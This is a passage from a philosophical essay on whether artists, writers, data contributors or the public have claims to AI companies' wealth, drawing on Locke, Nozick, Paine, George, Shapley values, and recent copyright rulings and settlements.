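2. Someone who mixes their labour with materials they are free to use owns the result.
3. Artists mix their labour with things no one owns, such as techniques, stories and ideas.
4. So artists own their works.
5. Using what someone owns without the consent they are due is a kind of theft, even if the owner keeps the original.
6. Developers trained image generators on billions of pictures without asking the artists.
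7. So the developers stole the artists' labour.

Goetze compares an AI developer to a thief who bakes a cake with grain stolen from a farmer. The thief has done real work but has no right to the cake.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. One objection is that we normally condemn theft because the victim no longer has the thing, whereas the artist still has the picture. Goetze answers that all kinds of theft disrespect the owner's right to decide how the thing is used. Someone who secretly photocopies your diary wrongs you even though you still have the diary.

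Even if the argument succeeds, it supports compensation for the use of the work more clearly than it supports a share of the profits. If a baker steals grain and makes a famous cake, he owes the farmer for the grain and perhaps a penalty as well, but it doesn't follow that the farmer owns the bakery.

### Whether training is like learning

The most common reply to artists and writers is that AI systems learn from other people's work just as people do. Kandpal and Raffel, who favour paying contributors, give a good example in support of this reply. A software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's products much faster, and gets a promotion. She owes the blogger nothing, although the post led directly to her promotion. Painters also learn from other painters, and if all unlicensed learning were theft, nearly all art would be too.

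Goetze replies that artists share their work on the understanding that other people will look at it and learn from it, and that artists generally welcome this. They had no such understanding with companies that copy billions of pictures to build a product, so the companies had to ask permission. Similarly, people who post their birthday on Facebook for their friends can object when advertisers use it.

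This is plausible, but the lack of an understanding could support either side. Search engines also copied the web without prior agreement, and most website owners came to accept this, largely because search engines sent them visitors. This suggests that people care about how copying affects them as well as whether they were asked. Goetze's point about scale fits this better. A human imitator makes a few pictures a week, while an image generator can produce cheap substitutes for the work of thousands of artists at once. Goetze adds that royalties would not fix this, because artists would still lose the chance to earn a living from their craft.

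Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, looks for the difference between human learning and AI training in the learner. The philosopher James McIntyre had argued that a website owner may ban copying tools just as a gallery may ban cameras. Bozenhard objects that this protects website owners better than artists. Most artists are more dependent on Instagram than it is on them, and its owner, Meta, trains its own AI on public posts going back to 2007.

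Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", the responsibility creators have for how they use other people's work. We praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* and blame plagiarists, and we could ask either of them for reasons. We can't hold an AI system responsible in this way because it is not a person, so according to Bozenhard we may restrict AI training without restricting human learning.

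The weakness in this argument is that a company makes the system, so we can ask Anthropic's staff why they copied a book and blame them if their answer is bad. Bozenhard considers a version of this reply and warns that it may create too much responsibility, with a great many people answerable for the same thing. But that is true of most things large companies do, and we still hold them to account. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea. It gives a reason to treat training differently from learning, but it doesn't establish how much anyone should be paid.

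### One contributor and all of them

If contributors should get a share in proportion to what they added, each person's share would be almost nothing, though the total would be large.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose every tenfold increase in the number of contributors adds $10 billion to the value of an AI system, so that with n contributors:

V(n) = $10 billion × log₁₀(n)

Suppose an AI system is worth nothing with one contributor and gains $10 billion in value each time the number of contributors grows tenfold. With 100 million contributors, it is worth $80 billion. If one person withdraws, the value falls by about $43. Paying everyone $43 would cost $4.3 billion, or about 5% of the system's value, yet if everyone withdrew, the whole $80 billion would disappear.

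The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join, doesn't give the contributors more. The calculation includes the company as one more party and assumes that the company and the text are worth nothing without each other. If the company joins after half the contributors, it gets credit for everything their text makes possible, which is already $77 billion. Averaged over all orders, the company gets about $75.7 billion and each contributor gets $43 again.

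Substitutes leave contributors worse off, as in the earlier 90-unit example. Kandpal and Raffel point to collections of public-domain and openly licensed text that run to hundreds of billions or trillions of words. A company that lost access to every copyrighted book would still have this text.

The contributors can matter together even if no one of them matters alone. In an election won by a million votes, the voters chose the winner even though no single vote made a difference. So no one can apply the rule "pay people what they added" without first deciding whether to measure each person's contribution separately or everyone's together.

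### Putting a price on training text

Researchers have tried to measure what each text adds. The direct method is to remove the text, train the system again and see how much less likely it is to produce a given answer. This would take a new training run for every text, which is far too expensive, so most researchers use an approximation. They calculate the direction in which a training text moves the system's parameters and the direction that would make a particular answer more likely. If the two match, the text gets some of the credit for the answer. Others have adapted the Shapley value to data.

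According to Kandpal and Raffel, many methods of measuring how much each training text contributed to a model's answer are still too slow for large language models. A faster method looks for training texts that resemble the answer, but they think it is probably too inaccurate to decide how much anyone is paid. Most web pages also don't record who wrote them in a form a computer can read, so even with a perfect measurement, it would often be unclear whom to pay.

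Very few contributors are as easy to trace as the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski. He had uploaded many fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, which made them ideal training data. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding his name to a request gave better pictures. Its developer, Stability AI, disabled this after he objected, but a small fee for each use of his name would have been simple to collect.

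Kandpal and Raffel instead estimate what it would cost to have people write the training text from scratch. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This gives the following prices.

| Text | Words | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 2,000 | $4 |
| Academic paper | 5,000 | $11 |
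| Novel | 70,000 | $150 |
| Textbook | 300,000 | $642 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 40 million | $85,560 |

At these rates a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and in every case the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For GPT-4 it was 300 times, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 it was 6,000 times. They also compared the cost of the text with the yearly revenue of ten companies. It was more than a tenth of revenue at eight of them, and more than the entire revenue at three.

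The assumptions are deliberately low. The fifteenth edition of the *Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing, which is almost 400 times the estimate. So a set of texts priced at $10 billion might have cost nearer $4 trillion to produce if all of them met that standard, though most web text doesn't. The $10 billion is less than 1% of Anthropic's value when it went public, and the $4 trillion is more than twice that value.

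A bigger problem is that the cost of writing something is not the same as what it adds to an AI system. A dull novel takes as long to type as a good one. People also wrote most of this text for readers, employers or friends, and were often paid for it at the time. If a dozen companies train on the same blog post, it is hard to see why each should owe the blogger the full cost of writing it. The estimate does show that the industry uses an enormous amount of other people's work, which matters if effort is a basis for desert.

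Actual sales of personal data bring in far less. Furendal cites a finding that most people who sell their data through companies set up for the purpose earn $5 to $15 a month, which is less than the price of the cheapest Claude subscription.

Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as an alternative to paying up front. A 10% royalty on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have come to $3.3 billion, or $33 each if split among 100 million contributors.

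### Consent and Stack Overflow

Some contributors, such as the programmers on Stack Overflow, did accept terms of service. Furendal notes that the later sale of their answers was surprising, because the forum had banned answers written by AI and prided itself on human ones.

Users can reasonably say they didn't agree to have their work used to train models. Many of them signed up years before most people outside the field had heard of training data. The terms they accepted were what economists call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover everything that might happen. A programmer who spent an evening explaining a bug to a stranger for free might have felt differently about giving that help to a company that would sell it.

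On the other hand, people often sign away rights without knowing what they will be worth. A novelist who sells the film rights for a small sum usually can't get them back if the film is a hit. But the novelist knew she was selling film rights and was paid for them, while the programmers got reputation points and the pleasure of being useful, and had no chance to ask for more.

If the right to refuse belongs to the website, as McIntyre proposes, the website can use it to collect the money itself, as Stack Overflow did in this sale. Publishers such as *The Atlantic* and Vox Media, and platforms such as Reddit, have also made licensing deals with AI companies. Whether a writer gets any of that money depends on the writer's contract with the publisher or platform.

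### What the courts have awarded

In the United States the main legal question is fair use, a rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. The first ruling on AI came in February 2025, against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool using material from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and that this was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported.

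AI companies did better in June 2025, when two judges in California ruled on cases about books. One held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not shown enough evidence of harm to their sales, but said that copying books to train AI without permission would often be illegal.

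Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026 (Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). It covers nearly half a million books, so each book gets a little over $3,000 before lawyers' fees, about twenty times what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel. The whole settlement is about 0.1% of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in November.

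On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first American appeal decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which produces new text or images, but lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that nobody can own a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea. The combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

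These awards are poor evidence of what contributors deserve. The $3,000 is for how Anthropic got the book, so an author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand and scanned gets nothing from the settlement, even if that book contributed more to Claude's training. Every book on the list counts the same, whether it is a classic or a forgotten manual. The sum also reflects what Anthropic stood to lose in court, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work. And the money goes to whoever holds the rights. Thomson Reuters won the Ross case as the owner of the headnotes, not as their author.

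*Good models borrow, great models steal* (Chesterman, 2025) points out that the EU and Singapore, by contrast, have both created exceptions that allow some computer analysis of existing works. A writer's legal claim to payment can therefore depend on where the copying happened, which suggests that the law isn't measuring what the writer deserves. The settlement does show that AI companies can afford to pay some contributors and will do so when they have to.

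### Bargaining together

If contributors are weak because each of them is dispensable, they might do better as a group. In the example above, each of 100 million contributors gets $43 when they join one at a time. If they form a single union, there are only two parties, neither of which can produce anything alone, and the Shapley value splits the $80 billion equally. Each contributor then gets $400 for the same work.

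*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives a further reason to organise. In a competitive market, the price of a thing falls towards the cost of making one more, and copying a text costs almost nothing. So if writers compete with each other, the price of their text will fall towards zero, however useful it is. Copyright has held that price up, but AI systems can extract the ideas and facts in a text, which copyright doesn't protect. Vincent and colleagues expect writers to respond by writing less or keeping more of their work secret.

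One proposal is for journalists, researchers and artists to pool their rights in organisations that negotiate for them. These organisations would bargain over money, what companies may do with the data and what companies must disclose. The main legal obstacle is that competition law may treat such groups as cartels, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to state clearly that they are allowed. Lanier and Weyl think the organisations could also vouch for the quality of their members' data, which would give companies a reason to deal with them.

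A writers' union would face serious practical difficulties, because writers outside it can undercut it and companies can use free text or text written by AI systems instead. Compulsory payment might also help the richest companies, since small rivals couldn't afford it. Kandpal and Raffel mention this worry, and their figures lend it some support.

The hardest problem is that the union can only withhold new work. A strike stops a factory, but an AI system keeps what it has already learned from the strikers' work. Labellers, reporters who cover current news and programmers who solve new problems would have bargaining power, because companies will need them again next year. The people who wrote most of the text that today's systems learned from, many of whom are dead, would have very little.

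## The claim from legitimate title: property, consent and the Lockean proviso

An investor who made a quick gain on Anthropic shares may not deserve the money, but most people would still say it belongs to the investor, who paid the asking price to a willing seller. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may justly keep things they don't deserve, as long as they acquired them properly. An AI company that relies on Nozick doesn't need to argue from contribution, effort or risk, but it has to defend the whole history of how it got what it owns.

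Nozick sets out three principles in the chapter *Distributive Justice*. Justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before. Justice in transfer covers how an owner may pass it on, for example by sale or gift but not by fraud. Rectification covers what people owe when someone has broken either of the first two principles. If every holding in a society actually arose in line with these principles, the distribution is just, however unequal it is. A holding isn't just merely because it could have arisen that way, so a thief isn't entitled to money that his victims might have given him freely.

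Nozick calls most rival theories "patterned" because they match people's shares to some quality such as merit, need, effort or marginal product. Clark and Mankiw both defended a pattern of this kind. But people also get money from bets, gifts, bequests and lucky finds, so no single quality explains who ends up with what, and Nozick sees nothing wrong with that.

### Wilt Chamberlain and the paying customers

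Suppose a society has distributed its wealth in whatever way you think fairest. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket. A million people come to watch in one season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick points out that the fans had a right to their money under the first distribution and chose to spend it on him. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. If the first distribution was just and people changed it through free choices, it is hard to see how the new one could be unjust.

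To keep the original pattern, the state would have to stop people spending as they wish, or keep taking the money back. Nozick held that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought the only legitimate state is one that protects life, liberty, property and contracts.

Anthropic's small customers look a lot like the fans in Nozick's example who freely pay to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. A student who pays for Claude could have spent the money on something else. The investors who bought new shares when the company went public also did so freely. If Nozick is right, people outside these deals have no claim on the money that changed hands.

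But the Chamberlain argument starts from a distribution that the reader has accepted as just, so it can't show that a company had a right to what it was selling. Chamberlain sold his own playing, which no one else could claim to own. Suppose a promoter had instead filled the arena by showing film of his games without his permission. The fans would have paid just as willingly, but Chamberlain would have had a complaint. AI companies sell the output of systems that learned from other people's text, so they need a separate argument that they acquired those systems properly.

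### How far labour reaches

That argument usually comes from John Locke, who held that people own what they mix their labour with. Goetze used this idea on behalf of artists. AI companies can use it too, since their staff collected and cleaned the text and trained the network on it.

Nozick questioned how much a person comes to own by mixing labour with it. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, it isn't obvious whether he comes to own the patch or the whole planet. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice without gaining the sea. *Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) adds that Locke's argument is circular, since it explains property by labour after assuming that labour is property. The paper also cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection that nobody can measure how much labour a thing contains.

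AI companies can mostly avoid the Mars problem because they claim to own only the parameters, which didn't exist before the training run, and not the web pages they copied. Nozick's second doubt is harder for them to answer. If labour gives people a right to things because it makes them more valuable, it is unclear why the worker should own the whole thing and not just the added value.

The philosopher Edwin Hettinger argued that intellectual property such as an invention draws on the work of many earlier people, so the last person to work on it can't claim its whole market value as the product of their own labour. In the simpler case of land, if a farmer clears a field worth $100,000 and it then sells for $150,000, the clearing added $50,000.

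Nobody knows what the equivalent of the $100,000 is for an AI system. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that training materials account for most of an AI system's value and that the work in the companies' offices is incidental. But its evidence is Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of the cost of writing the text, which doesn't measure how much the text adds to a system's value. Text that anyone can copy sells for close to nothing, so using market prices instead would credit the company with nearly all the value. The paper also notes that rival companies train on the same public collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Differences in value between their systems must therefore come from something else, such as research, private data or chips.

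Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, replies that Hettinger and Nozick misread Locke, who did not think of labour as physical toil that creates economic value in proportion to the effort. If so, an AI company needn't calculate what share of the value it added. But Mossoff also notes that Locke applied his theory to intellectual property, and authors did their work before any AI company did. His reading, which helps the companies answer Hettinger, may therefore also support authors' claims against them.

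It is also unclear whose labour counts. For the text and pictures AI systems produce, *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) lists the user, the engineers and the many creators of the training data as candidates. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, makes a case for users, who increasingly shape AI tools to their own values and goals. The AI system does a lot of the work too, but Locke counted the grass his horse had bitten as his own property, so he would presumably have let a company keep the code its system writes.

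### Two versions of the proviso

Locke held that people may take from the common stock only if they leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition now called the Lockean proviso. His example is a man who drinks from a river and leaves as much water as anyone could want. Land, however, can run out, and Nozick describes an argument that the proviso would therefore forbid all private land. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to claim. Yusuf broke the proviso by taking the last plot. The person who claimed land before Yusuf then left him no plot he could rightfully take, so that person broke the proviso too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first person to claim land.

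To block this argument, Nozick distinguishes two ways of losing out. Zoe may lose the chance to claim a field of her own, or she may lose the use of land where she grazed her sheep. The strong proviso forbids taking land if doing so causes either loss and nothing makes up for it. The weak proviso considers only the loss of use, so Yusuf may take the last plot if Zoe can still graze her sheep elsewhere. Nozick adopts a version of the weak proviso, and adds that someone who would otherwise break it may still take the thing if they compensate the people who lose.

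He also leaves out harm from competition. If you gather unowned wood, make chairs and draw customers away from the local carpenter, the carpenter is poorer but has no complaint under the proviso.

### A displaced translator

虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four Chinese translators, reports that rates for written work fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. It attributes the drop to AI and to foreign companies cutting back their business in China.

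Suppose AI causes a translator's rate to fall from 400 yuan per thousand characters to 175. If she translates 40,000 characters a month, her monthly income falls from 16,000 yuan to 7,000. If cheap AI services and cheaper goods are worth 2,000 yuan a month to her, she now has the equivalent of 9,000 yuan a month, which is 7,000 less than before.

Under the strong proviso, the translator might have a small complaint. She can still read and study everything on the web, but she may have lost the chance to build something from it. A translators' cooperative could once have gathered text in two languages for almost nothing and trained its own system. Furendal argues that extracting the value in this data will never be as cheap again, because the leading companies have already used most of the good text and AI-written pages are filling the web. Latecomers would then have less than "as good". But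 the only loss the proviso covers is her small chance of part-owning a translation system, not her lost fees.

Under Nozick's weak proviso she has no complaint. She still has the use of the text, and her income fell because her customers found a cheaper supplier. Nozick says much the same about a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. His use of the chemicals does not make sick people who can't afford the drug worse off.

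It is reasonable to leave losses from competition out of the proviso in ordinary cases. If a second translator opens an office across the street, she owes the first one nothing. But an AI system may have learned from the first translator's own work. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports that Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing, raised the question of how far developers may use copyrighted translations for training. If the translator owned her translations, they were never part of the common stock, and her complaint is that someone took her property.

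### Worse off than when?

If we count every gain and loss, including those from competition, the answer depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare with her present 9,000 yuan. The figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Her monthly position there (yuan) | Her position now, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The text stays public and nobody trains AI on it | 16,000 | 7,000 worse |
| This company does not train on it, but a rival does | 9,000 | No different |
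| Nobody has ever owned private property | 1,000 | 8,000 better |
| The same AI exists, and the public owns part of it | 10,500 | 1,500 worse |

Nozick mostly has something like the third row in mind. He calls the baseline very low compared with what a society with private property can produce, and concludes that only catastrophes, such as a desert with one remaining water hole, would violate the proviso. Thomas Paine, quoted in *AI automation is enclosure*, set a similar floor in 1797 when he wrote that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began. Almost any AI company could meet that standard. But a few pages before drawing his conclusion, Nozick said that the choice of baseline needed more investigation than he could give it.

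The second row suits companies in a race, but if each may point to the next, nobody is responsible for the translator's loss.

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, attacks Nozick's baseline with an example. Two people, A and B, live off unowned land, and each gets 10 bushels of wheat. A then claims all the land, organises the work better, pays B 11 bushels and keeps 15. This satisfies Nozick's condition because B has more than before. But B might have organised the work just as well, and would then have got the 15 by claiming the land first. Cohen asks why B should accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if B held back out of consideration for A. Under Nozick's condition, A's claim would stand even if B had invented the better way of working and A had only claimed the land.

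Some people in the AI case are in B's position. University researchers published their methods for anyone to use, and companies that kept their own systems private made fortunes partly by using those methods. Cohen also points out that B must now take A's orders, which B may mind no matter how much wheat there is. Similarly, translation agencies increasingly have translators correct machine drafts at a lower rate.

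Cohen's argument undermines Nozick's baseline better than it supplies another. If every reasonable alternative counts, someone would always have done better under one of them, so no economic system would pass. Cohen accepts this and gives up the proviso as a test of economic systems. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* also accepts this for the sake of argument, but defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that no proviso limits what people may take. On his view, the translator would have no complaint, whatever the baseline. But neither would thirsty travellers when the owner of the last water hole sets the price, and Nozick kept a proviso partly to deal with that case.

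### Free text and cheap answers

Libertarians can reply that AI companies have left the common stock of text as they found it. A sceptic in Furendal's chapter compares text to a stream on which a company builds a hydroelectric plant. The company owns the electricity, but the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another plant. The analogy is a good answer to the charge that the companies have taken the text away from the public, but a weaker one to Furendal's point that the text was easiest to exploit the first time.

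Another reply is that cheap AI may leave even displaced workers better off. For the translator to break even against the first row of the table, AI would have to be worth 9,000 yuan a month to her instead of 2,000. This could happen if it led to a treatment for a disease she would otherwise have died from. Displacement may also be milder than falling rates suggest. 樊 reports that China has about 6.87 million translators and that the number is growing by 0.9% a year, although machines alone deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs. However, the number of translators does not show how much they earn.

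Locke thought that labour adds to "the common stock of mankind". The legal scholar Justin Hughes observes that it doesn't if the labourer keeps all the new wealth. Other people gain only if they can get the product for less than it is worth to them, so Locke's argument depends on AI staying cheap. Nozick would limit what the owner of the last water hole may charge, even if the other holes dried up by accident. He would not limit what a drug researcher may charge for a new drug, because anyone could get the same chemicals. An AI company falls somewhere between these cases, since the web's text is easy to copy but the chips are scarce.

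Frazier suggests that Locke's rule against taking more than one can use before it spoils might apply to companies that hold a great deal of compute, but admits that the chips will probably not sit idle. Frazier applies the rule more confidently against film studios and other copyright holders who keep their data from AI developers.

### What contracts can transfer

People can pass on only what they own. Stack Overflow's terms of service let it sell members' answers to AI developers, but not a newspaper article that a member pasted into an answer, because the member never owned it.

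Nozick requires transfers to be voluntary and free of fraud, and leaves some of the details to each society's conventions. Societies could therefore differ on whether people give up their rights by clicking "I agree" under forty pages of terms. His theory doesn't determine which of them is right about consent.

Venture contracts are much better evidence of consent. Founders and investors have lawyers, read the terms and can walk away. Their contracts settle how they will divide the company among themselves, but not what the company owes to anyone else. If two people voluntarily agree to share a bicycle that one of them stole, it still belongs to its owner. A company that wrongly took an author's book is more like the baker who stole grain. It owes a debt, and the shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid it.

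### What a company owes for what it took

*Entitlement Theory Without Entitlements* gives Nozick's standard for rectification: people should have what they would have held if nobody had ever violated anyone's rights.

Suppose a company trained an AI system on a novelist's book without buying the licence it should have bought. If the company had respected her rights, it might have paid her $500, so she has lost $500 plus interest. Or she might have refused, and the company would have trained on something else. In that case she has lost control over her book, and perhaps some sales to readers who now ask the AI system for stories instead. She would not own part of the company in either case.

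A novelist's compensation depends on what she lost, so it does not rise with the company's profits as a share of them would. If two companies copy her novel and one goes bankrupt while the other becomes worth a trillion dollars, they owe her the same amount.

There are exceptions. Young companies that are short of cash sometimes pay in shares. If the novelist would have accepted $500 in shares and the company has since grown a hundredfold, she is now $50,000 short. A union of writers with the power to stop the training run might have insisted on a share of profits, in which case rectification would include one. But nobody can know what bargain people would have made, and a company has an incentive to assume a cheap one. A court might also make the company give up its gains to deter theft, but that goes beyond restoring what the novelist would have had.

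Much of the history that Nozick's theory depends on can't be recovered. Cohen grants that this makes it hard to draw policy from the theory but doesn't think it refutes the theory. *Some General Remarks on Private Property* argues for a cut-off date, since much property that now counts as legitimate goes back to violent seizure. A cut-off makes sense for land seized centuries ago. It would be hard to justify for AI, because most of the copying happened within the last decade or so and the companies can check which collections of text they used, though they often can't tell who wrote the pages in them.

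Later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick suggests a rough rule for cases where the records are incomplete, which is to arrange society so that its worst-off group is as well off as possible. He reasons that victims of past injustice and their descendants are more likely to be in that group. He also allows that past wrongs might be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. Anyone who cites Nozick against taxing AI fortunes therefore has to argue that the companies' use of other people's work was not a wrong on that scale.

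## The claim of everyone to a common inheritance

Nozick assumed that land and other natural resources belong to nobody until someone takes them. An older tradition holds that they belong to everybody, so whoever takes them owes something to the rest. If the same is true of knowledge and culture, people could have a claim to AI wealth even if they wrote none of the training data.

### From Paine's fields to George's city

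In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, Thomas Paine argued that everyone is born a joint owner of the earth because nobody made it. But a farmer who clears a field can't separate the improvement from the ground, and over time people came to treat the ground as his too. Paine thought the farmer owned only the value he had added and owed everyone else a "ground-rent" for the land.

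Paine proposed a tax of a tenth on estates when their owners died, and about a tenth more on whatever went to people other than direct heirs. He didn't blame the current landowners or want to take back their farms. The prime minister had put England's wealth at £1,300 million, and Paine assumed that a thirtieth of it changed hands by death each year. The tax would therefore raise about £5.7 million a year, enough to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, provided some of the rich didn't collect. The rich would qualify too, because Paine saw the payment as a right, not charity.

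He gave no calculation for the tenth, though he wrote elsewhere in the pamphlet that cultivation had made land ten times as valuable. The American economist Henry George came closer to a method in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George described a settler who picks a spot on an empty plain of equally good land. Other people settle nearby, a city grows around the farm, and the land becomes worth a fortune, whatever the farmer has done to the soil. George concluded that the community creates the value of a bare site. He wanted to tax away the site's rent and leave buildings, crops and wages untaxed.

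More recently, the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka have combined this idea with Nozick's view that people own themselves, which is why they are called left-libertarians. Steiner argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, and that anyone who holds more should pay the difference into a fund for everyone else. He also counts the estates of the dead as unowned, because he thinks the dead have no rights. Otsuka argues that each person's share should give them the same opportunity for a good life as others have, so someone with a severe disability would get more than an athlete.

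### From land to knowledge

Paine had already extended the argument to wealth other than land. He wrote that someone alone on an island, or even a continent, would never get rich. He argued that whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, and that they owe part of it back.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, tried to estimate how much of people's income comes from a common inheritance. His *UBI and Flat Tax* (2000) compares incomes in the richest and poorest countries and attributes most of the gap to social capital, which people can draw on because they belong to a particular society. Simon thought the members of a society own this capital jointly. He estimated that it produces about 90% or more of income in rich countries, which he thought was enough to justify a flat income tax of 90% on moral grounds. He settled for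 70%, which by his reckoning would still leave people with about three times what they had earned through their own efforts.

Simon's figure has the same problem as marginal products. If an American engineer moved to a very poor country, her income might fall by 90%, so her society seems to produce 90% of it. But if she stopped working, all of it would disappear, so she seems to produce 100%. The shares add up to 190% because she and her society produce the income together. Simon's comparison shows that she couldn't earn as much without her society, but it doesn't show that she earned only a tenth of her income.

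*Unjust Deserts* (2008), by the political economist Gar Alperovitz and the writer Lew Daly, compares generations. It cites Robert Solow, who found in 1957 that American output per hour had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and attributed 87.5% of the increase to technical change. Workers in 1949 produced more mainly because people knew more, and most of what they knew came from others. Alperovitz and Daly add that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

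Everyone in 2022 had inherited the same knowledge, yet only a few people built ChatGPT. Defenders of the builders will point to this, and it explains why those few might deserve more than their contemporaries. But it doesn't give them a special claim to the part of the value that comes from what everyone inherited.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs uses the idea to defend a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. He argues that well-paid jobs and chances to invent things are partly gifts, which society hands out unequally. In a passage that Furendal quotes, Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght describe the taxes behind a basic income as fees that producers pay for using "what we have collectively received". On this view, the taxes are like the fee a market trader pays the town for a pitch in the square, which few people would call a confiscation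 of her profits.

### The versions made for AI

Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data Justice*, reject the view that companies must be free to use whatever data is public. They argue that free use increases inequality, since AI producers benefit from the data and keep the profits, and that the people who made the information public did not and could not expect it to train AI systems. They propose a progressive data-use tax, with a rate that rises with the amount a company uses. For example, with invented rates, a company might pay nothing on its first trillion words, $100 per million words on the next nine trillion and $500 per million after that. A university lab that trained on 500 billion words would owe nothing, and a company that trained on 20 trillion would owe $5.9 billion.

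The argument from what people could foresee gets weaker every year. Someone who answered a programming question in 2010 didn't know the answer might be used to train AI, but someone who answers one today does. The inequality argument doesn't weaken over time, but it would apply equally to a company that got rich without using any public data, so it doesn't depend on a common inheritance.

Mathias Risse's *Data as Social Facts* (2023) starts from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued in 1609 that no country could own the high seas, because nobody can occupy the ocean and one ship's passage leaves the water unchanged for the next. Risse builds on this argument to develop an account of collective ownership of the patterns in data. His earlier paper, *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021), contrasted this view with the usual comparisons of data to oil, labour or intellectual property.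 One phone's position reveals almost nothing about traffic, but the positions of ten thousand phones reveal a jam, a pattern that no single driver made. English grammar is a similar pattern, and language models learn it from millions of people who weren't trying to teach it.

Grotius's argument could also support the AI companies, though. If nobody owns the sea, anyone may sail on it without paying a fee. Applied to data, this would let companies train on anything public, as long as they didn't stop others from doing the same. It might even require them to publish their parameters, but it wouldn't entitle the public to payment. For that, Risse needs the further claim that everybody owns the patterns, which the analogy with the sea doesn't establish by itself.

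Furendal treats data much as Paine treated land. Since one person's data is worth almost nothing alone, he proposes treating everyone's data as a "digital commons". On this view, training AI on that data is a kind of enclosure, like the fencing of English common land into private fields. AI companies therefore owe compensation to everyone, including people who have never posted anything, because the claim comes from joint ownership and not from authorship. He adds that this should arguably also apply to data that AI systems produce, since it comes from the same source.

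Whether everyone has a claim to the common inheritance makes a great difference to who gets paid. In December 2025, an Indian government working paper proposed that AI companies share revenue with registered rights-holders through the organisations that collect their royalties. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the proposal doesn't recognise the wider information commons. On Furendal's view, a farmer in Bihar whose family passed on songs and proverbs has as good a claim as a registered songwriter.

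Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) argues for a shared claim to AI wealth that hardly depends on training data. Its author, Jay Chaudhary, expects most of that wealth to come from systems that improve themselves in ways nobody fully controls, and concludes that no person or company can justly own it all. Chaudhary compares this to Alaska, where companies profit from pumping oil and residents still get a dividend. The argument resembles Paine's remark that man did not make the earth. But a company did make the first system, and it pays for the compute that every later one runs on, so its claim resembles that of an orchard owner, who keeps the apples even though the trees grow them.

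### Whether anyone has lost anything

Enclosure hurt English villagers because their sheep could no longer graze on fenced fields. Text is non-rival, so a company that copies a web page leaves it there for everyone else. But Botero Arcila recalls in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data* that some scholars wanted data governed as a commons partly because it is non-rival, and hoped that people would reuse it widely.

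Against the sceptic with the hydroelectric plant, Furendal argues that extracting the value in this data will never be so cheap again. Part of his evidence is "model collapse", in which systems trained on the output of other systems get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024, but in their main experiments each new model was trained on its predecessor's output instead of the original human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the human text and add the machine-made text to it.

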